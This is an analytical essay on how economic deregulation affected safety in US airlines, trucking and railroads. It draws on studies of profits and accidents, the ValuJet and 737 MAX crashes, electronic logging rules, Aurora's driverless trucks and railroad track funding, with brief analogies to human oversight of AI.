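Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, studied the histories of Pratt & Whitney jet engines. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines significantly longer between major overhauls, even after he controlled for other influences, but the engines did not shut down in flight more often. Kennet suggests that airlines timed, and perhaps performed, their scheduled overhauls better, while paying less attention to minor problems in between.

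A second study, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance (replication data)* (Kennet, 1994), models an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the expected cost of running the engine longer and risking a failure. The model fits the engine histories after deregulation but not before. This suggests that the protected airlines had not been minimising their costs, and that some of their spending on overhauls bought no extra reliability. But Kennet had data on only 42 engines from seven airlines, and shutdowns are rare, so he could have missed a small increase in risk.

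Mechanics mostly kept their jobs or found similar ones. *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics* estimates that 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs moved from the old long-distance airlines, called trunks, to smaller companies. Mechanics' real wages at the trunks changed relatively little, unlike truck drivers' pay after trucking was deregulated.

### Profits and accidents

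If market power protects safety by giving airlines more money, they should have more accidents after less profitable years. Rose tested this in her 1990 study with data on 35 large scheduled US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts of rare events, in which

expected accidents = departures × exp(Xβ).

X stands for an airline's characteristics and β for the strength of their effect on its accident rate. Rose was most interested in the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profits. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign flights and operations in Alaska. Finally, she adjusted for each calendar year, which removed the effect of improvements that all airlines shared, such as better air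 traffic control.

Airlines with higher profits had fewer accidents in the following year. The coefficient on the operating margin was −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54. An airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points could expect about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. This counts against the explanation that some airlines have good managers who produce both profits and safety.

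The link was strongest among small airlines, those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year. For them, a margin one percentage point higher went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the six largest airlines, which included American, Delta and United. Because accidents were so rare, this difference could be due to chance, so she also examined incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident and were almost thirty times as common. A one-point rise in margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones, but slightly more at the largest.

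Incident figures depend partly on how honestly airlines report. Rose argues that if struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, the link between low profits and danger at small and medium-sized airlines would be even stronger than she found. At the largest airlines, higher profits brought no measurable improvement in safety. Rose's possible explanations include easier borrowing and closer scrutiny by the FAA and the public. She says her results do not support a case for or against deregulation. That would require knowing how deregulation affected profits and whether airlines had previously spent too much or too little on safety.

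A later study found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Peter Madsen's research on 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety to reach it. An airline could face that temptation with or without strong competitors.

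### New airlines and commuter airlines

Market selection would be expected to favour new airlines that spent less on safety. Rose's review cites an estimate that passengers on 19 new jet airlines in 1979–86 faced a risk of death of 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. Only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, but the new airlines flew so little that these three accidents produced a very high rate.

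When researchers counted all accidents rather than only fatal ones, new airlines had no higher an accident rate than established airlines. One study of 105 airlines found that the newcomers' rate was less than half that of established airlines, and suggested that the FAA watched newcomers more closely. But new airlines had more accidents caused by pilot error, about 0.60 per million departures compared with 0.16 for the trunk airlines, possibly because their pilots had less experience or training.

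Commuter airlines, which fly small and mostly propeller-driven aircraft, took over many of the small-town routes that jet airlines abandoned after deregulation. From 1979 to 1985 they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the trunk airlines. The largest commuter airlines, which usually replaced the jets, were safer than the rest and made fewer stops. On 60 sampled routes where commuter airlines replaced jets, the estimated risk rose from 0.60 to 0.87 deaths per million trips. The risk of driving the same routes was 1.9 to 2.3.

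Commuter airlines also became safer while competition increased. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for them on pilot qualifications, training and maintenance, and in 1979–85 their passenger death rate was less than half what it had been in 1970–78. Most of the improvement came from fewer accidents involving equipment failure, pilot error or bad weather, three kinds of accident that the new rules probably helped to prevent.

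Passengers can also give airlines a motive for safety by avoiding those that crash. Rose reports a study of fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, which found that when passengers were on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day. Before deregulation, accidents had almost no effect on demand. After deregulation, an airline that had an accident may have lost 10% to 15% of a month's traffic, although this estimate rests on 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant. If the difference is real, competition strengthened the motive by giving passengers other airlines to choose from.

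### How ValuJet lost track of its contractor

ValuJet, a low-fare airline, began flying in 1993 with two aircraft and had about fifty by 1996. It bought old jets and paid other companies to do its heavy maintenance. In the spring of 1996 one of these companies, SabreTech, removed old oxygen generators from aircraft that ValuJet had bought. Oxygen generators get very hot when they fire, and the work instructions required a safety cap on each one. SabreTech had no caps, but its mechanics signed off the work anyway. Other employees boxed the generators, labelled them as empty and returned them to ValuJet.

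On 11 May, ValuJet's ground staff loaded the boxes into the hold of Flight 592 in Miami. A fire broke out soon after take-off, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed SabreTech for mishandling the generators and ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold, and for monitoring ValuJet's maintenance poorly.

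Outsourcing meant that an airline could be responsible for the work of mechanics employed by another company. ValuJet's staff saw a label and a signature, and nobody opened the boxes to check. Contracting does not have to weaken oversight. Commuter airlines in the network of the larger airline Allegheny matched the jets' safety record between 1970 and 1980, and Rose doubts that easier routes or better aircraft fully explain this. Allegheny may have supervised them well. ValuJet, by contrast, was growing faster than its ability to supervise contractors.

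ValuJet could have paid for more inspectors, since it earned about $68 million in 1995 on revenue of less than $370 million, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure. The FAA's oversight was weak too. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider recertifying the airline, but ValuJet kept flying until the FAA grounded it in June. At the time, the law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote later that year, which made it clearer whom the FAA's inspectors were supposed to serve.

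### How many people should be in the cockpit?

Automatic systems do much of the flying on a modern airliner, while pilots monitor and correct them and take over when they fail. Crew size therefore directly measures how much human oversight an airline pays for. In the 1950s a cockpit could hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article in Bosnian on single-pilot airliners.

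By the late 1970s, better equipment had made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary on most flights, but many jets still carried a flight engineer to watch the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. Manufacturers wanted to sell new jets that needed only two pilots. The main pilots' union objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. The task force concluded in July that safety did not require a third crew member. The union accepted the decision, and the Boeing 757 and 767 entered service with two pilots.

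Deregulation gave airlines more reason to eliminate the flight engineer, since they could no longer count on regulated fares to cover a third cockpit salary. But European airlines also adopted two-pilot jets in the 1980s, while their governments still controlled most routes and fares, so automation was probably the main reason. Passengers' risk of death kept falling. Some human oversight becomes unnecessary as machines improve, and protection from competition that preserved every job would also preserve this unnecessary oversight. The debate over train crew size raises the same problem.

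Manufacturers now want to reduce the crew further. Forbes reports that Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to study single-pilot flights, and that Airbus worked with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific on a plan to reduce long-haul crews by 2025. Long flights often carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns sleeping. Under the proposal, a long flight could operate with two pilots, one flying alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA's current rules forbid this because they require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet in commercial service.

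In *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a June 2025 study commissioned by EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that it was not currently possible to show that letting one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In a simulation they cite, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. No available sensor system detects this as reliably as a pilot does. A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. A pilot flying alone also has no second opinion. In one simulated flight, a pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and did not correct it until the other pilot returned.

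The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems meant to help a lone pilot, so nobody outside the companies could judge how well those systems would work. The simulator experiments also had limits, such as the small number of participants in one of them. But the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove a pilot, and few industries that use AI have a similar rule.

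Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from the change unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, which are presumably one reason airlines put extra pilots on long flights. While those limits remain, an airline would have to pay for new equipment and training but could not reduce its crews, so it has little motive to leave one pilot alone.

EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, EASA said manufacturers should first develop and prove the new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots. According to the flying magazine FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and so has jobs to defend, took this to mean the idea had stalled. Work on automation continues, however. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in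 the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

Airlines have kept two pilots through decades of price competition because the law requires all of them to. The FAA recently ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). These jets have needed two pilots since 29 September 2026 (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemption did not cover airliners.

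### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers face far fewer competitors than airlines do. Boeing and Airbus make almost all large passenger jets, and a new rival would need many years and billions of dollars to compete. If market power protected safety, Boeing should have been well placed to build safe aircraft.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that used about 15% less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing responded by putting new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, because developing a new aircraft would have taken much longer. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose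 down automatically.

The software acted on the reading of a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes of a Lion Air jet in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the Lion Air pilots countered the software more than 20 times without knowing it existed. They were at the controls but lacked the information and time that human oversight requires.

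Cost was one reason for the omission. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the new version without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Mentioning a powerful new system in the manual would have made the requirement more likely. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed.

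Delegated certification made it harder for the FAA to find the problem. The FAA has long lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, but the manufacturer still pays these employees and controls their careers. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed this conflict of interest, along with pressure to compete with Airbus. It cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees with this role reported undue pressure. Proposals to test AI models as regulators test aircraft could have the same weakness if developers' own staff did the testing.

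Investors and customers gave Boeing little reason to act after the first 737 MAX crash, a Lion Air flight. Boeing's share price reached a record in March 2019, four months later. Its heavy losses came after the second crash, when regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The US grounding lasted 20 months. Rose saw a similar pattern after an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded the DC-10. She suggested that investors may have been reacting more to the regulator than to the damage to the company's reputation. Even after the MAX returned to service, an airline that no longer trusted Boeing would have had to wait years for an Airbus.

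Boeing could easily have afforded a safer design. It earned more than $10 billion in 2018 and spent over $40 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and early 2019. The claim that market power protects safety is therefore too broad. Rose's results support only the narrower claim that keeping small airlines out of financial trouble may prevent some accidents. They give no reason to expect that a company that is already financially secure would become safer if its profits rose.

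Rivalry with Airbus explains much of Boeing's haste in responding to the A320neo and its promise to Southwest, so someone who favors protecting companies from competition could argue that Boeing faced too much of it. But a monopolist would also have saved money by reusing an old design and letting its own employees approve it, and the airlines would have had no other manufacturer to buy from.

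## Trucking after US deregulation in 1980

The United States opened its trucking industry to competition in 1980, and thousands of small firms entered. Starting a trucking company takes little more than a used truck and a driver, whereas starting an aircraft manufacturer takes billions of dollars. Trucking customers had less reason than airline passengers to care about safety, because they did not ride in the trucks they hired. About four in five people killed in large-truck crashes in 1980 were outside the truck. If competition leads firms to neglect safety, the effect is likely to appear in trucking.

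### How Congress opened the industry

From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) decided who could haul most freight between states and supervised their rates. Between 1940 and 1980, according to Econlib's *Trucking Deregulation*, a company could rarely get permission for new business if anyone objected. Carriers had to file their rates 30 days in advance, and the ICC normally suspended a rate if a rival protested. From 1948 carriers were also exempt from antitrust law. They set rates together in groups called rate bureaus, which Land Line's *What a bunch of cheapskates* describes as legal price-fixing. These rules protected established truckers by limiting licences and allowing them to coordinate.

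The rents were so large that a permit alone could sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Drivers in the Teamsters union received a good part of these rents. Rose estimated in 1987 that union drivers had earned about 50% more than non-union drivers under regulation, and that the gap fell below 30% after deregulation. Other workers did badly under regulation. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center notes that weak competition made discrimination easier, and that Black drivers worked mainly in lower-paid local jobs.

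The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made permits much easier to get. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*, the Act also let carriers raise or lower rates by 10% a year without approval and required the ICC to drop rules that forced trucks to take roundabout routes. The commissioners then went well beyond what the Act required. Traynor's *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety* concludes that the Act removed virtually all barriers to entry. Federal safety rules, including limits on driving hours, stayed in force.

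By 1990 more than 40,000 carriers held ICC licences, over twice as many as in 1980. Econlib reports that real rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% between 1977 and 1982. Established carriers had paid for permits and terminals, and newcomers without either could easily undercut them. Drivers' real earnings fell by about 30% between 1977 and 1995, according to the labour economist Michael Belzer in *Sweatshops on Wheels* (2000).

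Deregulation did not cause all of this. The ICC had begun to loosen its rules about three years before the Act, and according to a 1982 Cato Institute assessment, two recessions in a row made it hard to separate the effects of reform from those of a weak economy. Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in 1982 that the economy was the likely cause of unemployment in trucking, although it found that the Act had increased competition and the number of firms. But a recession cannot explain why pay stayed low into the 1990s. *Economic-Regulation and Highway Safety in the Trucking Industry* (Traynor and McCarthy, 1993) reports that studies generally found that deregulation lowered prices, wages and rents without much effect on service quality.

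### From lower rates to tired drivers

Critics feared that low rates would eventually cause crashes. They reasoned that carriers earning less per load would pay drivers less per mile, and that drivers would work longer to make up the loss and become tired. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* records a related fear, that firms were cutting their safety budgets to stay competitive.

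Most long-distance drivers earn money only while the truck is moving, so the pay system rewards long hours, as the freight news service FreightWaves points out. For example, a driver who covers 2,500 miles a week at 40 cents a mile earns $1,000. If the rate falls to 32 cents, the driver needs to cover 3,125 miles to earn the same amount, which takes 12.5 more hours of driving each week at an average of 50 miles an hour. Drivers often earn nothing while waiting at a warehouse, which gives them a reason to leave those hours out of their logbooks.

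When pay falls, some people work less and others work more. Belzer and Sedo's *Why do long distance truck drivers work extremely long hours?* (2018) used a survey of drivers from the late 1990s to study this. At low mileage rates, drivers worked more as the rate rose, but beyond a certain rate they chose shorter hours. This fits drivers who aim for a target income and stop once they can reach it. In *Sweatshops on Wheels*, Belzer describes long-distance drivers who typically worked more than 60 hours a week, which was the federal limit for many of them.

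Evidence linking fatigue to crashes is less precise because fatigue leaves no physical trace. Federal investigators examined 963 serious truck crashes from 2001 to 2003 and judged that 13% of the truck drivers had been tired. Low pay can also cause crashes without fatigue, by leading experienced drivers to quit. In Overdrive's *A Fairer Shake*, the president of the carrier CFI blamed low freight rates for both poor wages and high driver turnover.

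Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer tested the link between pay and crashes in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (2006). In February 1997 J.B. Hunt, a large trucking company, raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39%. Drivers who stayed through the raise had fewer crashes afterward, even after the researchers controlled for age, experience and type of work. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but better retention reduced crashes only by keeping older and more experienced drivers.

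The study compares one company before and after a change, so anything else the company did in 1997 could have contributed to the result. *Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodríguez and Sedo, 2002) similarly found that among 102 truckload carriers, 10% higher compensation went with about 9% fewer crashes, but careful companies may both pay well and train well. Hunt's decision also shows that a firm in a competitive market can choose to pay its drivers more. Hunt presumably did so because replacing them so often was expensive.

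### Why the national crash rate fell anyway

The comparison across carriers suggests that a 30% fall in pay should have made truck crashes about 30% more frequent than they would otherwise have been. National figures show no such jump. Truck accidents did increase in the first half of the 1980s, as the economy recovered and trucks drove more. But deaths in large-truck crashes fell from 5,971 in 1980 to 5,272 in 1990, while the total distance trucks drove grew by about a third. Deaths per 100 million truck miles fell from 5.5 to 3.6.

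Road traffic as a whole became safer in the same decade, with deaths per 100 million miles falling by 38% for all vehicles combined and 34% for trucks. If the truck rate had also fallen by 38%, it would have reached about 3.4 instead of 3.6. States raised the drinking age, punished drunk drivers more severely and began to require seat belts, and both cars and roads improved. Many of these changes made truck crashes rarer or less deadly regardless of what truckers did, because truck crashes often involve cars. From 1982 the federal government also paid states to inspect more trucks at the roadside, and in 1986 Congress ordered national standards for truck drivers' licences. All these improvements could hide a small effect of deregulation, whether harmful or beneficial.

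Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argue that earlier researchers had looked only at how low freight rates put pressure on safety spending. They added the end of route restrictions and the change in the total distance firms drove. Both matter because the number of crashes equals the crash rate per mile times the miles driven. Suppose a truck had to carry a load 500 miles and return empty because its permit covered freight in one direction only. If it can now carry freight both ways, it drives half as many miles per load, and crashes per load fall by half even if the driver is no more careful. Cheaper freight has the opposite effect because it puts more trucks on the road. Using accident data to estimate their model, they found that deregulation had not made the roads more dangerous and might have made them safer.

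This result concerns the roads as a whole, and some carriers can become more dangerous while the average improves. If established carriers cut their rate from 5 deaths per 100 million miles to 3, and newcomers with a rate of 5.5 take over a fifth of the traffic, the average still falls to 3.5. Safety researchers examined both overall safety and differences between carriers early on. *Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988) reports on a three-day conference that Northwestern University held in 1987 about the effects of the airline and trucking acts.

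In *Deregulation, New Entrants, and the Safety Learning Curve* (1988), Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara found that new carriers had more accidents per mile than established ones and complied less well with safety rules. As the title implies, they thought that firms learn safety with practice. Deregulation may therefore have added risk by keeping a larger share of the industry inexperienced at any one time, even if no established carrier cut its standards. A 1999 law requires federal or state officials to audit each new carrier's safety management soon after it starts operating, which checks newcomers without keeping them out.

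The national figures do not show that competition favoured the cheapest and least careful carriers on a large scale, but they cannot rule this out among the smallest firms. In a later presentation, Corsi (2012) started from the premise that deregulation had no direct link to safety risk. But he still listed as open questions whether unprofitable carriers are less safe, as Rose found for small airlines, and whether new carriers are less safe.

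### Electronic logs and faster driving

Federal limits on drivers' hours began in the 1930s, decades before deregulation. Levinson notes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the rules ever since when following them got in the way of earning money. Drivers recorded their hours on paper, so a roadside inspector could seldom prove that a neat logbook was false.

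Congress decided in 2012 to require electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck moves. *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014), a proposal from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, bases the rule partly on the 1935 law that had protected truckers from competition. Deregulation had ended that protection but left the law's safety powers in place. The rule took effect in December 2017, and the government forecast that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

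Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested that forecast in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (2021). They combined data from millions of roadside inspections with data on all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices before the deadline, so the study could compare them with the small carriers that the rule forced to change.

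Drivers obeyed the hours limits more often under the rule. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect, and by more than 50% once inspectors enforced it strictly. But accidents did not fall among independent drivers and small fleets, and their unsafe driving increased relative to that of large carriers, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that the rule may have increased crashes overall.

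Scott and colleagues explain the result as offence displacement, the idea from criminology that people who can no longer break one rule break another instead. A driver may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. If a warehouse delays the driver for five hours, only nine remain for driving. A driver with a paper log could hide the delay and still drive for 11 hours, but one with an electronic log has only nine hours to cover the same distance. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, that the increase in speeding suggests drivers were rushing to finish within the window. Replacing hours violations with speeding may be a bad trade for safety. In the federal study of 963 crashes, 23% of truck drivers were going too fast for the conditions, while 13% were tired.

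The data end nine months after the rule took effect, so drivers and warehouses may have adapted since. Crashes are also much rarer than violations, so a small drop in crashes is hard to detect. But the devices left the financial pressure in place, because small carriers still earned by the mile. They made only one way of gaining miles harder to hide. A rule requiring insurance reviewers to spend 20 minutes on every claim would have a similar weakness, because a computer can record the time but not whether the reviewer thought about the case.

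### Driverless trucks and PACCAR's observer

Drivers' wages and benefits make up roughly 40% of the cost of running an American truck. Leaving out the price of the automated system, the formula for the oversight share implies that a carrier that kept a person in every self-driving truck would face a drastic disadvantage if the elasticity of demand were 2.5 or more. Demand for freight is probably less elastic than that, but shippers treat one truck much like another, so a smaller saving could be enough to win their business.

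Limits on driving hours keep drivers alert, but they also increase the saving from replacing them. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving trucks, advertises freight that moves around the clock without the limits that apply to human drivers.

Texas has allowed vehicles without a human driver since 2017. In spring 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Less than three weeks later it put a person back in the seat at the request of PACCAR, the maker of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, which had supplied the vehicles. *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) gives the reason as "certain prototype parts" in PACCAR's base vehicle. Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote that the company's tests showed no need for the person but that it respected its partner's wishes. He did not say which parts were of concern.

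Accounts differ on whether the observer could intervene. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could do so if needed. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle. An Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers neither drove nor intervened in driverless mode, and were there to watch and to help after a truck had pulled over. If the spokesperson was right, PACCAR had put a human in the cab without restoring human oversight, because the observer had the information and time to act but not the authority.

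PACCAR was in a good position to insist on a human observer. RTTNews' *Paccar Inc. Q3 Income Climbs* (2026) reports that PACCAR earned $847.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports that Aurora lost $234 million on revenue of $3 million in the same quarter. PACCAR also had a stronger motive to require human oversight than the sheltered insurer, which keeps whatever it saves on reviewers. PACCAR's name was on the trucks and it could face lawsuits after a crash, but it did not pay the observers' wages. A supplier in that position risks little more than a customer's goodwill by demanding a human.

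Aurora responded by finding other trucks. In February 2026 it announced a new fleet that would run without "partner-requested observers" (MarketBeat, *Aurora Innovation Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). It bought tractors from International, another manufacturer, and hired the engineering firm Roush to fit them with Aurora's system. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported their launch that July with no one behind the wheel. An Aurora employee may ride in the rear seat on some trips but does not supervise the driving.

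PACCAR did not change its position. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July that it had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). The exception is a group of Peterbilt trucks that use technology from Kodiak, one of Aurora's competitors, and run without people on private roads in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico. PACCAR's demand therefore kept a person in the front seat of Aurora's driverless trucks for about 14 months, until Aurora had another supplier. Four groups make almost all the heavy trucks sold in the United States, yet one of them could not maintain this requirement alone.

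Factory delays have since limited Aurora more than PACCAR's caution has. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late parts and quality checks slowed assembly in the autumn. By early December, Aurora had built or put into service just over 20 driverless trucks and planned to add 20 a week, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026). At that pace, it would have about 100 by the new year, down from the couple of hundred it had expected in July. Federal regulators have helped by granting a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use warning lights on the cab after a breakdown, so that nobody has to get out and place warning triangles on the road.

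None of this proves that PACCAR was right about the risk. Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Even at the crash rates of 1990, trucks covered about 28 million miles for every death, so Aurora's record is far too short to show whether its system has a higher or lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Aurora says in its own summary of an outside review that the reviewer, Edge Case, found its safety case well structured.

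PACCAR answers to its shareholders and customers, and the drivers who share the road with its trucks have no say in when it drops its condition. PACCAR has commercial reasons to drop it. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with factory-built trucks in early 2027, and Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that PACCAR and Aurora are working out how to install Aurora's next system on PACCAR's assembly lines.

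## Railroads after US deregulation in 1980

Deregulation exposed American airlines and truckers to new rivals, but few companies can afford to build a second railroad beside an existing one. When Congress deregulated the railroads in 1980, it mainly gave the existing companies more freedom to set prices, close lines and merge. Their profits recovered, they spent more on track, and accidents became much rarer. By the 2010s a handful of large, profitable railroads dominated the industry, and most of them were cutting staff.

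### Why regulated railroads let their tracks decay

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which later regulated trucking too, began supervising railroads in 1887, when they had little competition on land. By the 1950s trucks were taking much of their best-paying freight, but the ICC still controlled railroad rates. Before 1980, according to the magazine Regulation (1987), a railroad had to justify each difference in rates by proving a difference in cost, under court-like rules of evidence. Closing an unprofitable line was also difficult. Railroads rarely faced challenges from new railroads, but they earned little extra profit from this protection because trucks took the customers who had a choice and the ICC limited what railroads could charge the rest.

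Penn Central, the largest railroad in the Northeast, went bankrupt in 1970. In 1976 the federal government combined it with several other failed railroads to form Conrail. Railroads short of cash postponed repairs. Trains ran at 10 miles an hour on the worst track, and cars sometimes derailed while standing still.

Besides lacking money, a nearly bankrupt railroad has less reason to prevent accidents, because its shareholders have little left to lose. Even a solvent railroad had little reason to repair a line that it wanted to close. Under a rule called open routing, shippers could also make a railroad hand their cars to another railroad, even when the first railroad could have carried them the whole way. Workers then had to uncouple the cars and sort them into new trains, a job called switching. *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties* (McLaughlin,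 2022) calculates that in 2019 crews on the largest railroads suffered 2.7 times as many casualties per hour when switching as on ordinary runs.

Congress tightened railroad safety rules before it loosened economic regulation. A 1970 law gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) authority over all aspects of railroad safety, and the agency set track standards and enforced them with inspections and fines. The Staggers Rail Act of October 1980 then freed most rates and let railroads negotiate private contracts with shippers. It also ended open routing, made it easier to close lines and set deadlines for regulators to decide on mergers. The Cato Institute points out that, unlike the airline and trucking acts, the Staggers Act only partly deregulated its industry. Regulators kept some control over what railroads charged customers who had no alternative.

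### Captive shippers and the cost of track

Such customers are called captive shippers. GAO's *Freight Rail* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, defines them as shippers served by only one railroad, with no affordable alternative by truck or barge. Many chemical plants and grain elevators are captive shippers.

Suppose that a line costs $10 million a year to maintain, and that hauling each carload costs another $1,000. Trucks would take 20,000 of the line's carloads if the railroad charged more than $1,200 for them, while another 10,000 are captive, meaning that their shippers have no practical alternative to the railroad. If the railroad charges everyone $1,200, it has only $6 million left for the track after hauling costs, and the line decays. If it raises the rate for captive shippers to $1,800 and keeps the other rate at $1,200, it has $12 million. Captive shippers then provide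 a third of the traffic and two-thirds of the money for the track. The law allows this pricing because regulators can review a captive shipper's rate only if it reaches 180% of the variable cost of the haul, which is $1,800 here.

Deregulation therefore improved safety partly by letting railroads use their market power to charge higher rates, which gave them the money to repair track. They also had a financial reason to repair it, because a derailment damages a railroad's own track and trains, and federal law lets injured employees sue the railroad. Maintenance that prevents derailments can pay for itself, unlike the reviewer who stops an insurer from wrongly refusing coverage.

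Most shippers nevertheless did well. Americans for Tax Reform (2025), a campaign group that opposes new rules for railroads, cites industry data showing that rates have fallen by more than 40% after inflation since the Act. These data measure average revenue per ton-mile, which also falls when railroads carry more bulk freight over long distances. The average does not show what captive shippers paid. Winston (2016), in *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, finds that railroads passed on some of their savings in lower rates and offered faster, more reliable service. He recommends abolishing the remaining controls.

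Giving captive shippers a choice of railroad could make railroad work more dangerous. McLaughlin wrote his comment to oppose reciprocal switching, a proposal that would have required railroads to hand some shippers' cars to a competitor. He calculated that each 1% increase in switching hours would cause about four more casualties and 12 more accidents a year. He did not know how much switching would increase, and he did not estimate what shippers would gain.

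### How much safety did the Act bring?

According to Federal Railroad Administration figures, American railroads had 11.4 train accidents per million train-miles in 1980, 4.7 in 1990 and 4.1 in 2000. Safety rules, technology and railroads' finances all changed in those years, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

McLaughlin's comment includes a study that he and Jerry Ellig published in 2016, *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. They analysed the seven largest freight railroads and Conrail from 1978 to 2013, using a model that is, in outline,

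accident rate = a + b₁S + b₂(1/T) + b₃F + b₄(F × S) + b₅E + b₆(E × S) + controls.

S is 1 in years after 1980 and 0 before, and T is the number of years since the Act. F and E measure how much safety and economic regulation, respectively, applied to railroads two years earlier. They are based on counts of words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules, with each rule weighted by its relevance to railroads. The terms that include S let the effect of each kind of regulation change after the Act. The controls include a time trend, the state of the economy and lasting differences between railroads.

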